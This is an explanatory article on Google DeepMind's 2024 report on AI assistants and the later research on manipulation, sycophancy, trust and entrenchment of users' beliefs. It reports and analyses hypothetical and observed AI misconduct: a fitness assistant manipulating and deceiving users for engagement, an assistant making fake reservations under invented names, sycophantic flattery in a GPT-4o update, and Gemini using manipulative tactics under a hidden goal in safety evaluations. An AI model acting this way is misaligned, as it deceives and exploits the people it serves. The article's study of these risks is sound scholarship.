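# Google DeepMind's 2024 report "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" on personalization and harm to users' beliefs

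## What the report is and how it argues

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, is a 274-page report on the moral and social questions raised by handing everyday tasks to AI. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, published it on April 19, 2024. It examines software that can hold a conversation, work out what a user wants and do it, for instance by booking a trip or managing a calendar. Its 20 chapters cover topics ranging from safety and privacy to jobs and the environment.

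Part of the report concerns how AI assistants could affect people's beliefs. An assistant that knows its user well might manipulate that user, gain more trust than it deserves or reinforce opinions the user already holds, and millions of such assistants might gradually reduce the set of facts that a society shares. All of these can be called epistemic harm, meaning damage to the ability of a person or a society to form true and well-founded beliefs.

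### Authors and reception

Google employed most of the report's 57 authors and was also building the assistants they assessed. Fifty-two authors list Google DeepMind, Google Research or Jigsaw, another Google unit, as an affiliation. Four of the other five came from University College London, Delft University of Technology, the University of Edinburgh and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, and the fifth worked independently.

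Iason Gabriel, a political theorist at Google DeepMind and one of the report's three lead authors, described its origins in Google Workspace's *Thinking through the ethics of AI assistants* (2025), an interview on a company site. He said the collaboration lasted almost two years and began with the question of what would come after language models, the systems behind chatbots. The organizers asked specialists in economics, sociology, computer science and other fields to apply what they already knew to a world full of AI agents. They asked privacy researchers, for example, what privacy would look like once agents dealt with each other on people's behalf. Gabriel and Manzini (2024) announced the report in *The ethics of advanced AI assistants* and called it the first systematic treatment of its subject.

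On May 14, 2024, less than four weeks after the report was published, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented agents that reason, plan and remember as core to the company's vision, starting with what they could do for shopping (Hendrix, 2024, *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants*). Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at Edinburgh and one of the report's outside authors, told Hendrix that incentives in the commercial AI sector do not match the outcomes people want from it. In the same interview, Gabriel stressed that developers have a duty to think ahead because they know earlier than anyone else what the technology may look like. Both points are fair, since insiders have early knowledge of a product but also reasons to go easy on it. Even so, Gabriel and colleagues are fairly critical of developers. They warn that developers may harm users' well-being by tuning assistants to what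 users like in order to have a winning product, and may cultivate dependence where locking users in is profitable.

The first reviewers admired the report's breadth. Andrew Maynard, in *Are we ready to navigate the complex ethics of advanced AI assistants?*, called it a "behemoth" and "essential reading" for anyone developing or deploying such systems. Billy Perrigo, in a profile of Gabriel for TIME, thought it was perhaps the fullest account yet from a leading AI company of the limits that autonomous AI needs. Perrigo also cautioned that Google now makes most of its money from advertising, although its founders warned in 1998 that ad-funded search engines would favor advertisers over users. The earliest news story, Axios' *Google finds AI agents pose fresh ethical challenges*, noted that companies were building these tools but had mostly not deployed them.

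### What counts as an assistant

Gabriel and colleagues define an AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural language interface whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in one or more domains and in line with the user's expectations. They wrote the definition to be useful for ethical analysis and did not try to capture how people ordinarily use the term. Their example of a restaurant booking illustrates most parts of the definition. When a user requests a table for that evening, the assistant asks about cuisine and location and checks the user's calendar for clashes. It then searches the web, presents options, and fills in the restaurant's online booking form.

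An AI assistant is an *agent* because it takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, toward a goal and with some independence, whereas a calculator or a translation tool follows a fixed routine. The authors do not attribute beliefs or desires to it. The *natural language interface* is the conversation, in text, speech or Braille, in which the assistant can ask as well as answer. Acting *for a user* limits the assistant's independence, since it works within goals that the user sets and should not pursue any of its own. A *domain* is an area of work, such as secretarial tasks or education, and an assistant may cover one or many. Acting *in line with expectations* means avoiding surprises, so an assistant that finds a plan the user would not have thought of should check before going ahead.

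A system's function, in this sense, is what its developers intend it to do. An assistant that sends an email its user never wanted is therefore faulty, but still an assistant. The definition also contains no moral test, so it covers assistants that manipulate their users as well as those that help them. The clause about expectations is in tension with the worries about belief, because an assistant that always agrees meets the expectations of a user who expects agreement. The authors recognize this danger in the chapter on misinformation, where they trace biased answers to the attempt to meet users' expectations.

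### Personalization and human feedback

Personalization means adapting an assistant's answers to one user, based on what that user says, does or has stored. It can be slight, such as adjusting how polite the assistant is, or it can shape the content. Gabriel and colleagues imagine a user who no longer visits news sites and instead gets a summary of the headlines that match their interests. Someone curious about string theory would get an explanation suited to what they already know, whereas a web search would return a page written for everyone. The authors describe this as a shift from retrieving information to generating it. The appeal for learners is obvious, but two people with the same question may never read the same text, and neither can easily see what the other got.

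The way developers train these systems adds to the worry. They start with a language model that has learned to predict the next word in a vast body of text, then have people rate its answers and train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure rewards approval, so it distinguishes true answers from merely likable ones only if the raters catch the difference. The authors note that raters make mistakes when a task is too hard for them. Gabriel told Axios that an assistant could offer people advice they like rather than good advice.

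### Alignment among four parties

*Alignment* is the effort to make an AI system pursue the right goals. Gabriel and colleagues consider four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society, which includes people who never use an assistant. Researchers have often considered only the system and the person or group using it. Gabriel and colleagues call an assistant misaligned when it disproportionately favors one party at another's expense. For example, it might favor the developer over users or society, or favor society by restricting users too much in pursuit of a goal such as national security. They also include cases in which the user or society suffers and nobody gains, such as when the system breaks.

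Vallor gave Hendrix an example of an assistant that serves its user too well. Someone wants a quiet restaurant for an anniversary dinner. The assistant books a table, then makes 50 more reservations under invented names so that the room is empty when the couple arrive. The user gets the evening they requested, but the restaurant loses a night's income and other diners can't get a table.

The word "disproportionately" matters because any useful assistant will favor its user to some extent. The authors want assistants to be "loyal but not too loyal", but they offer no formula for the right amount. They argue that principles from a fair process of public deliberation should settle how far each party's claims reach, and that intuition is enough in many ordinary cases. Intuition is clearly enough for the fake reservations. It helps less with an assistant that picks news to suit its user, because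 the user may be content and the harm to society is diffuse and slow to appear. An assistant whose privacy protections keep valuable data from its developer may fail as a business, but the authors clearly do not count that as a moral fault.

Gabriel and colleagues also go beyond the influential standard that Askell and colleagues proposed in 2021, which says assistants should be helpful, honest and harmless. Askell and colleagues valued honesty mainly as a means, because honest assistants help more and hurt less. Gabriel and colleagues find the standard useful in practice but think that truth may also matter for its own sake. If it does, a comforting falsehood does the user epistemic harm even when it leads to no bad outcome, which would not be true if honesty were only a means.

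### Forecasts from older evidence

Assistants of this kind barely existed when the report came out. The authors dated the earliest, including Google's Gemini models and Microsoft's Copilot, to the second half of 2023, and these were far from the assistants they had in mind. Products moved in that direction fairly soon. According to Google Workspace, by March 2025 Google had introduced several that could act on a user's behalf, including a research tool called Deep Research.

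Gabriel and colleagues call their method "sociotechnical speculative ethics". It is speculative because it deals with technologies that often do not exist yet, and sociotechnical because it studies the people and institutions around the software as well as the software. They justify speculating by arguing that once everyone can see what a technology does, people have already built their lives and businesses around it, and changing course is hard.

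The passage on persuasion is a good example of how the report argues. Studies of human speakers find that listeners more readily believe someone who seems trustworthy and expert. Assistants may well seem both, because they write fluently and are trained on so much text. If the same mechanism carries over from people to machines, users will tend to believe what assistants tell them. The conclusion depends mostly on this assumption, which the authors state openly.

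The report's evidence from older technology is mixed. Critics blame recommender systems, the software that chooses posts and videos on social media, for leading people to extreme content, but the report also cites recent studies that found no measurable effect on political beliefs. A little of the evidence is more direct. In a 2023 experiment by Bai and colleagues, language models swayed people's opinions on policies such as paid parental leave and restrictions on assault weapons. The experiment leaves open how a personal assistant would affect its user over months of daily conversation.

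The authors expect the report to have blind spots because specialists wrote it using the methods of foresight research. They ran no experiments of their own. They sought comments from outside experts but did not use participatory methods, which would have involved the people whom assistants will affect. They write that experiments and participatory research could clarify many of their "empirical conjectures". They also expect some risks to become evident only once people use the technology.

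The report's conjectures about belief appear mainly in four chapters. Chapter 9 is about influence, including the difference between giving someone reasons and manipulating them. Chapter 12 is about trust in assistants and the companies behind them. Chapter 16 covers misinformation and shared knowledge, and chapter 20 collects the risks and recommendations from the whole report. The report is still used as a guide to such risks. MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2026), a summary for a catalogue of AI risks, lists misinformation through excessive personalization as a separate category.

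The claims in these chapters are forecasts, and most are hedged with "may" or "could", such as the claim that assistants "may reinforce people's pre-existing biases". The hedging is slightly uneven. Of the four headings that summarize the risks in chapter 16, two include "may" and two have no qualifier (assistants "erode trust" and "drive opinion manipulation"), though the text under them goes back to "may". The report gives no probability or date for any of the four risks, which makes them hard to refute, because a harm that has not appeared could still appear later. The mechanisms are easier to test, since researchers can check whether, and by how much, assistants shift beliefs by the routes that Gabriel and colleagues describe.

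## The fitness assistant: manipulation, trust and dependence

The report's chapter on influence briefly describes an AI fitness assistant that a developer trains to maximize engagement, meaning how much people use it. The assistant might then withhold information about the risks of exercising too much, or exploit a user's worries about body image with a pop-up such as "keep working out to make sure you're date ready". The user keeps exercising and gets injured.

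Gabriel and colleagues give this case only one sentence, but it raises most of their worries about influence. People who install a fitness assistant generally want it to push them, so the concern is how it pushes them and for whose benefit.

### Five modes of influence

Gabriel and colleagues distinguish five ways to influence someone. The categories can overlap, and their definitions are morally neutral, so calling an act manipulative does not settle whether it was wrong.

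The most innocent form of influence is *rational persuasion*, which means giving reasons that a person can weigh, as when a fitness assistant explains that exercise is good for the heart. "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" treats it as generally acceptable because it respects a person's autonomy, with two exceptions. Good reasons can still lead someone into harm. Also, some choices, such as a career or parenthood, change what a person values, so even a well-argued push may intrude on the person's right to find out who they will become.

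*Manipulation* typically bypasses a person's capacity to reason. It may misrepresent the facts or exploit biases. The "date ready" pop-up works by stirring up insecurity and gives the user no reason to think that another workout is wise. Leaving out the risks is also manipulative, because the user then decides based on a distorted picture.

*Deception* is an attempt to make someone believe something false. The assistant would deceive its user if it called knee pain a sign of progress in order to prolong a session. Gabriel and colleagues doubt that assistants can literally intend to deceive. But language models are prone to producing plausible falsehoods, and a user who believes one may still get hurt.

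*Coercion* leaves a person no acceptable alternative. The fitness user can dismiss the pop-up, so the example isn't coercive, but it would be if the assistant threatened to publish the user's weight. *Exploitation* takes unfair advantage of a person's circumstances, and the victim may still gain from it. Someone dying of thirst in a desert is better off buying overpriced water than going without, yet the seller exploits them. "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" also describes an online casino that offers gambling addicts free bets when their cursor movements suggest they are about to leave. A fitness assistant that showed its body-image messages only to users with low self-esteem would exploit them in much the same way.

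Gabriel and colleagues point out that manipulation can result from a badly specified objective, meaning that the goal developers set in training differs from what they actually want, even if nobody at the company intends it. Suppose the developer wants healthy users but measures minutes of use, because minutes are easier to count. Training then strengthens whatever messages lead to longer use. A warning to rest sends users away and scores badly, while a remark that makes them anxious about their looks brings them back and scores well. After enough training, the assistant manipulates users, and the developer may not have noticed.

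### Six considerations for judging influence

Gabriel and colleagues judge influence by how it affects people's interests, autonomy and dignity, and offer six considerations for applying these values to a case.

One factor is intent, which includes indifference as well as malice. A developer that tracks engagement closely but never asks about injuries can't excuse itself simply by saying it meant no harm. Success also matters, because a failed attempt does less damage. But success is hard to establish, since the user might have overtrained anyway, so "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" holds that likely success can be enough to cause concern. Opacity counts heavily against the fitness assistant, because the user sees the pop-up but not the engagement target behind it or the warnings that never appeared.

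Threats, and the power to carry them out, play little part in this example. The split of gains and losses counts more heavily against the assistant, because the developer benefits from the extra use while the user is injured. The relationship also matters, because people expect advertisers to try to influence their feelings but expect better from a coach, a friend or a therapist.

Under the same considerations, an assistant that applies pressure can be acceptable. Gabriel and colleagues find it plausible that assistants may use advance commitments or well-timed prompts to help users reach long-term fitness goals. Someone who asks in January for stern reminders in February knows about the pressure, chose it and benefits from it. An assistant that exaggerates the dangers of sitting still but makes its user healthier is a harder case. The report gives the six considerations no weights, so readers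 who care most about harm and those who care most about autonomy could reasonably disagree about that assistant.

### How personalization builds trust

Chapter 9 also lists seven mechanisms through which an assistant could gain influence:

- Perceived trustworthiness, as with human speakers.
- Perceived knowledgeability, which an assistant can gain by writing in many registers.
- Personalization, which makes answers feel more useful and the assistant more familiar.
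- Exploitation of vulnerabilities, such as anxiety, a negative self-image or a lack of money.
- False information, which an assistant can build into a persuasive but misleading argument.
- Lack of transparency, including half-truths. A fitness assistant might say that it optimizes for health and leave out that it also optimizes for engagement.
- Emotional pressure, such as guilt-tripping, flattery or playing on fears.

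Personalization influences users' beliefs partly by increasing their trust in the assistant. A user tells the assistant about an old injury, a busy week and a wedding in June. Its suggestions begin to fit, so they seem more useful, and the user starts to trust the assistant as well as the suggestions. The user then becomes more willing to accept its next claim and to disclose more, which improves the fit again. But a good fit shows only that the assistant has information about the user, not that its advice is sound or serves the user's interests.

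Chapter 12 treats these as separate questions, each with its own kind of trust. *Competence trust* is trust that an assistant can do what it is supposed to do. *Alignment trust* is trust that the assistant, or its developer, has the right motives and commitments towards the user. In the chapter's example of alignment trust, a user regards a travel assistant as a trusted friend who books holidays to suit their tastes, but its developer designed it to favor flights and hotels from companies that paid for privileged access. The bookings may go through perfectly, so the user's competence trust is well placed, but their trust in the developer's motives is misplaced. They have little chance of finding out, because only the developer knows what the assistant optimizes for.

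Gabriel and colleagues contrast AI developers with doctors, who generally share their patients' goal of better health and are held to long-established professional norms. Developers have commercial goals that may conflict with their users' goals. Some philosophers object that people can only rely on machines, not trust them, because machines have no motives. Gabriel and colleagues keep the word "trust" partly because users experience the relationship as trust, and partly because there are always people behind the machine who may or may not deserve it. They also count too little trust as a failure, since a user who wrongly distrusts a capable assistant loses its benefits.

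There is now direct evidence that people judge an assistant's competence by qualities that have little to do with it. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people discuss a controversial topic, such as whether space exploration is worth the money, with a version of OpenAI's GPT-5. They randomly instructed the model to argue for or against, and to act extroverted or introverted. After three to five minutes, participants rated models that shared their opinion as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. Matching the user's personality had little or no such effect, and introverts rated the introverted model as less trustworthy and competent.

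This experiment supports the forecast that personalization can raise trust. Agreeing with the user raised both kinds of trust, even though arguing the user's side doesn't make a model more competent. A fitness assistant could presumably gain the same trust by endorsing whatever its user already thinks about diets. The experiment covers only a few minutes of conversation, so it doesn't show whether the effect grows or wears off.

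### Experiments with personal data

Personalization might also make an assistant more persuasive by helping it choose arguments that suit the listener. This effect is easier to test than the effect of trust that builds over months, and researchers have tested it repeatedly.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) analyzed debates involving 900 people, each randomly assigned a human opponent or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Some opponents of each kind also received the participant's age, sex, ethnicity, employment and political affiliation, according to Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating*. When GPT-4 had this personal data and the two sides were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was the more persuasive 64.4% of the time. The odds of participants moving toward its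 position were 81.2% higher than the odds of their moving toward that of a human opponent without the data.

That comparison changes both the speaker and the data. Isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The published paper reported a significant difference, but an *Author Correction* (September 2026) fixed a calculation error. GPT-4's odds were still 48.7% higher with the data, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive, although people have often cited it for that, including Eder and colleagues, who wrote before the correction.

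Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, worked on a much larger scale. In three experiments, later published in *Science*, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the models to change people's minds and measured agreement before and after on a 100-point scale. They tried three kinds of personalization:

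- They gave the model a participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it.
- They trained models on conversations that came with such information, plus nine facts such as age and party.
- They used the same information to train a second model that picked the most persuasive reply.

Personalization added 0.43 points on average, and no personalization method added more than one point. Training and prompting had larger effects. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and the best prompt, which told the model to supply facts and evidence, raised it by 27%, from 8.34 to 10.60 points.

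The two results are compatible, because the corrected interval from the debates is wide enough to easily include a small benefit like the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured. The comparisons also differ. The 81.2% figure compares a model that had personal data with a person who had none, while the 0.43-point figure compares models with models. A model can also learn a good deal about someone from conversation alone, which may reduce the advantage of having data beforehand.

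Studies of personalized written messages have had mixed results. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found in studies with 1,788 people that messages matched to a reader's psychological profile had more influence than generic ones. Hackenburg and Margetts had found no benefit from tailoring political messages to demographics, but in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) they agreed that this did not prove tailoring ineffective. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two experiments with donation appeals. Personalized appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one experiment, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. A fitness assistant with a mistaken profile of its user might therefore lose influence.

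The large study also found that the methods that made models more persuasive made their claims less accurate. One of these methods used a reward model trained to predict how far each reply would shift a person's opinion. This resembles the fitness assistant's problem, in which training optimizes for a measurable result and makes the assistant less honest as a side effect. The finding also suggests that an assistant can mislead people without knowing much about them, by making many claims that sound like evidence. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people still showed between 36% and 42% of the original change in opinion.

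These experiments all gave a model information about a stranger and measured the effect of a single message or a short exchange, so none tested an assistant that its user had come to trust over a year. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found too little evidence to say whether models or humans persuade better overall, and called for studies of how persuasion develops over time.

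### Dependence

Users who trust an assistant may also come to depend on it. Gabriel and colleagues foresee that users may hand it important life choices, lose skills they no longer practice, and think less critically because answers come so quickly. They add that it can be hard to tell whether a system is learning what a user wants or steering the user toward wants that suit its objective.

Someone who has followed the fitness assistant's plans for years may no longer know how to plan a week of training or when soreness means they should stop. Losing this knowledge makes them easier to manipulate, because they will find it hard to notice when the assistant leaves out a warning. They will also struggle to train on their own if the company shuts the service down.

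*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, September 2026) provides evidence on the first form of dependence. It studies how often people ask a chatbot for a judgment or decision on a subjective personal matter, which it calls using the chatbot as an oracle. "What should my fitness goals be?" is an oracle question, but asking for ways to work out one's fitness goals is not, because the user still chooses the goals.

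Fifty-two Americans gave the researchers access to labels and statistics from their ChatGPT or Claude histories, which covered 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. Among messages about subjective personal matters, the odds that a given person's message took the oracle form rose by about 40% a year. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named the role in which they used AI most, and participants ranked its role as decision-maker third when it was first. Afterwards, 19 said they intended to use AI less in this way. One asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?"

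However, oracle use stayed flat as a share of all messages, partly because people asked for fewer ghostwritten personal messages. The researchers also chose participants who already used chatbots for personal matters, and a larger public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 showed no significant overall rise.

Cheng and colleagues also looked for causes. They reanalyzed a three-week trial in which 1,015 people talked with a chatbot that flattered them, contradicted them or did neither. Oracle messages made up 5.4% of messages with the flattering chatbot, 5.5% with the contrary one and 4.4% with the balanced one. So an opinionated chatbot seems to invite more of these questions, whether it flatters or contradicts. In a separate experiment, people asked more oracle questions of a partner labeled as AI than of one labeled as human (20.0% of messages against 11.1%), but the two partners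 also behaved differently.

Asking for a decision is only the first step toward dependence. Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether people followed the advice, lost skills or thought less critically, so their study leaves those parts of the forecast untested.

### Google DeepMind's threshold and tests

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for models that could cause severe harm. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm. Google calls this threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

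The fitness assistant would probably fall below the framework's threshold. The framework treats manipulation as misuse, in which someone uses a powerful model to do harm, and the threshold covers only harm on a severe scale. A company that injures some of its customers while trying to increase engagement fits neither condition well. Google says its other safety practices cover lesser risks, but the threshold leaves out the accidental, commercially driven manipulation that worried Gabriel and colleagues.

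When the company announced the threshold, it told Axios that it had developed new tests with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The results appeared in March 2026 in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Four of its authors had also worked on the 2024 report. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement, then either read one-sided information cards or talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them in one direction. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in one version, and in another gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

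In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to manipulate, and 8.8% did when it was given only the goal. The 8.8% supports the claim that manipulation can arise without anyone asking for it, although these researchers did ask for one-sided persuasion. More manipulation did not reliably lead to more influence. On policy, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, and the two versions did not differ significantly.

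Health is the domain closest to the fitness example, and the model had the least influence there. Instructions to manipulate led more people to switch their preferred supplement, but neither version of the model made people significantly more willing to spend money on one. When given only the goal, the model was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training on health may have made the model duller, and that the health cards may have been unusually convincing. Appeals to fear and guilt, which Gabriel and colleagues counted among the mechanisms of influence, correlated with less change in belief, but this may be because the model used guilt mostly on people who were already resisting.

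These tests provide little evidence about personalization. Each participant interacted with the model only once, by text, and Akbulut and colleagues leave highly personalized manipulation to future work. King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the company uses the tests to evaluate its models and plans to extend them to cover audio, video and the ability to act for users.

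Article 5 of the final EU AI Act bans manipulative systems only where the manipulation causes or is likely to cause significant harm, which keeps the main limit of the draft that Gabriel and colleagues quoted. For their research, Akbulut and colleagues instead count manipulation as a harm in itself because it undermines a person's reasoning. By their standard, the fitness assistant does wrong even when its user ignores the pop-up and goes home to rest.

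## The election assistant: reinforced views and shared information

The fitness assistant mainly harms its own user, but bad political advice also affects other people, because the user votes. In their chapter on misinformation, Gabriel and colleagues imagine an assistant that knows its users' political views. Users ask it to find trusted election information, guide their choices or even vote on their behalf, although doing so may go against their own interests or society's.

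These tasks carry different risks. Questions about registration deadlines or polling place addresses have right answers that an assistant can look up. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, have partnered with the nonprofit Democracy Works to direct users to reliable information on such questions, according to Anchor Change, a newsletter whose author sits on the nonprofit's board. Advice about whom to support also depends on the user's values, which gives an assistant more room to tell people what they want to hear. A user who lets an assistant decide their vote no longer weighs the choice at all. Gabriel and colleagues fear that, in extreme cases, such reliance could make citizens less competent and less willing to take part in political debate.

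### Four risks and a chain of effects

Chapter 16 sets out four risks:

- Gullibility: users who trust an assistant's abilities may believe its false claims.
- Entrenchment: assistants may reinforce the views that users already hold.
- Polluted information: large amounts of inaccurate machine-written content may make it harder to tell what is true, and people may lose trust in all sources.
- Weaponized assistants: propagandists may use assistants to manipulate opinion covertly.

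The election assistant is an example of entrenchment, though its user could run into all four. Entrenchment is the hardest to spot, because it requires neither a false statement nor a malicious actor. Gabriel and colleagues expect it to develop in steps:

1. Developers train the assistant on human feedback, which rewards approval.
2. The assistant, which can also analyze data about its user's behavior, fits its answers to the user's worldview, and some of them become one-sided.
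3. These answers strengthen the user's confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information in ways that support existing beliefs.
4. The user becomes more resistant to factual corrections.
5. Across society, this worsens epistemic fragmentation, a breakdown of shared knowledge in which people hold conflicting pictures of reality and do not engage with each other's.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, is a real example of the first two steps. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it had made the model far too sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. It had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It also said that ChatGPT's memory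 of a user sometimes made the problem worse, though it had no evidence that memory generally did so.

The incident confirms that training on feedback can unintentionally make an assistant too agreeable. It also shows that users notice crude flattery and that a company can reverse it quickly, but a slight slant in answers about a tax plan would probably draw fewer complaints.

### How agreement can mislead

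In an invented example of the third step, a voter is 50% sure that a candidate's housing plan would lower rents. They ask an assistant about it three times, mention a hunch that it would, and get an agreeable answer each time. They count each answer as 2-to-1 evidence, meaning they think the assistant is twice as likely to give it if the plan would work than if it wouldn't. Their odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1, then 4:1, then 8:1, or about 89%. But an assistant that chooses its answers to agree with the user would have given the same ones whether or not the plan would work, so they carry no evidence and the voter should still be at 50%.

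The fourth step can follow from the same arithmetic. One sound 2-to-1 argument against the plan brings the voter down only to 80%, and it takes three to bring the voter back to 50%. A second voter who started at 50% with the opposite hunch is now 89% sure that the plan would fail. The two voters' average confidence in the plan is still 50%, but they now disagree sharply.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) prove a more general version of this. An unbiased chatbot draws each example d from the real world, or p(d | truth), while a sycophantic one draws it from p(d | h\*), where h\* is the user's own hypothesis. A user who doesn't know this applies Bayes' rule as usual, multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicts the example. Averaged over many users, the probability of each hypothesis doesn't change, so the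 group learns nothing, but each user becomes more certain of the hypothesis they started with. This happens even to users with no bias of their own, as long as they mistakenly believe that the examples don't depend on what they said.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three were even. Over three rounds, they stated a guess, rated their confidence and received further examples from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. When the examples were random sets of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. With the model's default behavior, 5.9% did, about the same as when the researchers told it to pick examples that fit the participant's guess (8.4%). On a 100-point scale, confidence rose by 5.4 points with the default model and fell by 56.8 points with random examples.

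Every example in the three conditions was meant to fit the true rule, so the harm came from which examples people saw. An election assistant could also entrench its user's views by choosing accurate facts that favored the user's candidate, and a fact-checker would find no error. But people have little at stake in a number puzzle, and Batista and Griffiths note that political beliefs may be harder to shift, or that the effect may be even stronger for them.

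### Evidence from political and personal conversations

Batista and Griffiths cite 2025 experiments by Rathje and colleagues that are closer to politics. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people more extreme in their attitudes and more certain of them. People also rated the sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again, which gives companies a reason to supply such answers.

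In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) studied how people and language models influence each other. They recruited 266 Americans and assigned each person one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. One group read a statement opposing their view. The others debated for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to oppose them. For some of these participants, the researchers also gave the model their demographic details, general opinions and written argument on the topic.

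People's opinions moved by 0.75 points on a five-point scale after reading the statement, 0.87 after debating the standard chatbot and 0.93 after debating the personalized one, but the differences were not significant. The chatbot's stated position moved more, by 1.19 points in the standard version and 1.48 in the personalized one. On average it moved toward neutral without switching sides. The extra movement with personalization is only suggestive, since chance could easily produce a gap of that size in groups of about 80. Participants noticed the chatbot moving closer to their view but underestimated how far.

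This supports the second step of the chain, because the chatbot accommodated its users despite instructions to oppose them. It doesn't support the third step, at least over ten minutes. The design also makes entrenchment hard to detect, because the chatbot started by arguing against the user, whereas the election assistant would start on the user's side.

The assistant's role also seems to matter. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models the same prompts with and without a description of an invented user, and had another model compare the answers. When the prompt asked for personal advice, the description made the models more willing to challenge the user. The personalized answer accepted the user's framing of the problem more readily in only 26.8% of comparisons, where 50% would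 mean no difference. In debates the effect reversed, and the personalized answer was more open to the user's opinion in 70.4% of comparisons. Personalized answers were generally warmer and more hedged in both roles.

Kelley and Riedl also ran ten-round debates with a single model. The model gave up its position significantly more often when rebuttals drew on the opponent's supposed personal experience, but not when it was only given a description of the opponent.

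An election assistant would both advise users and debate them, sometimes in one conversation. "Which candidate would be better for a nurse with two children?" is a request for advice, and personal details may well improve the answer. If the user replies that the assistant is wrong about their candidate, the exchange becomes a debate, and the same details may make the assistant give in. However, these results come from simulated users and an AI judge, so they describe what models write and don't establish how voters' beliefs would change.

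### Why a conversation might differ from a feed

The studies of recommendation algorithms that Gabriel and colleagues cite found no measurable effect on political beliefs. Platformer's *Three social media narratives we can probably retire* also reports a meta-analysis suggesting that people can relax about filter bubbles and rabbit holes. The forecast that assistants will entrench users' views therefore depends on conversations with an assistant affecting beliefs differently than a feed does.

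A feed selects from posts that other people wrote, while an assistant composes an answer to one person's question and can respond to that person's reasons. A feed also mixes posts from many people, and readers can discount one from an obvious partisan. An assistant is a single source that may seem to have no side, so its agreement can feel like a second opinion. The experiment by Eder and colleagues also showed that people trust a model more when it shares their opinion.

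But an assistant that can answer someone's reasons is also better at correcting them. The research on feeds is another reason to be cautious about this kind of forecast, since it once seemed just as plausible that personalized feeds would entrench political beliefs. The later steps of the chain therefore deserve less confidence, even though the earlier ones now have good support.

### The case that chatbots moderate opinion

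Several writers expect the opposite of entrenchment. The philosopher Dan Williams made the best-known case in his March 2026 essay "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion". He argues that social media moved power from experts to the masses, whereas language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). Hvylya reports that Williams compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago to assemble facts for citizens.

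An election assistant could plausibly give voters shared information. As the journalist Dylan Matthews points out in *Pro-social media*, the leading models are trained on very similar text, so they tend to converge on one view of reality and often keep giving it to users who don't want to hear it. Commercial incentives may also help. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, argues that developers build mainly for lawyers, bankers and other professionals, who need accurate answers, while social media rewards engagement. The effect could be large, since Kotran cites a 2026 Pew survey in which 42% of American adults used chatbots to search for information. Even a slightly biased summary may be an improvement if it replaces an hour of partisan videos.

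John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* tried to quantify the idea in a column of March 28, 2026. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) gives the headline as "Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite". Burn-Murdoch used language models to simulate users discussing politics with popular chatbots. The analysis then averaged each simulated user's opinion with the chatbot's answer, weighted 80% and 20%, and opinions moved toward the center.

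James Rosen-Birch, writing in UnHerd (2026), called this analysis "at best, questionable". Burn-Murdoch had justified the weights with the large persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues. But that study tested models that researchers had told to persuade, and it doesn't support a general shift of 20%. Rosen-Birch also objected that the column left out sycophancy.

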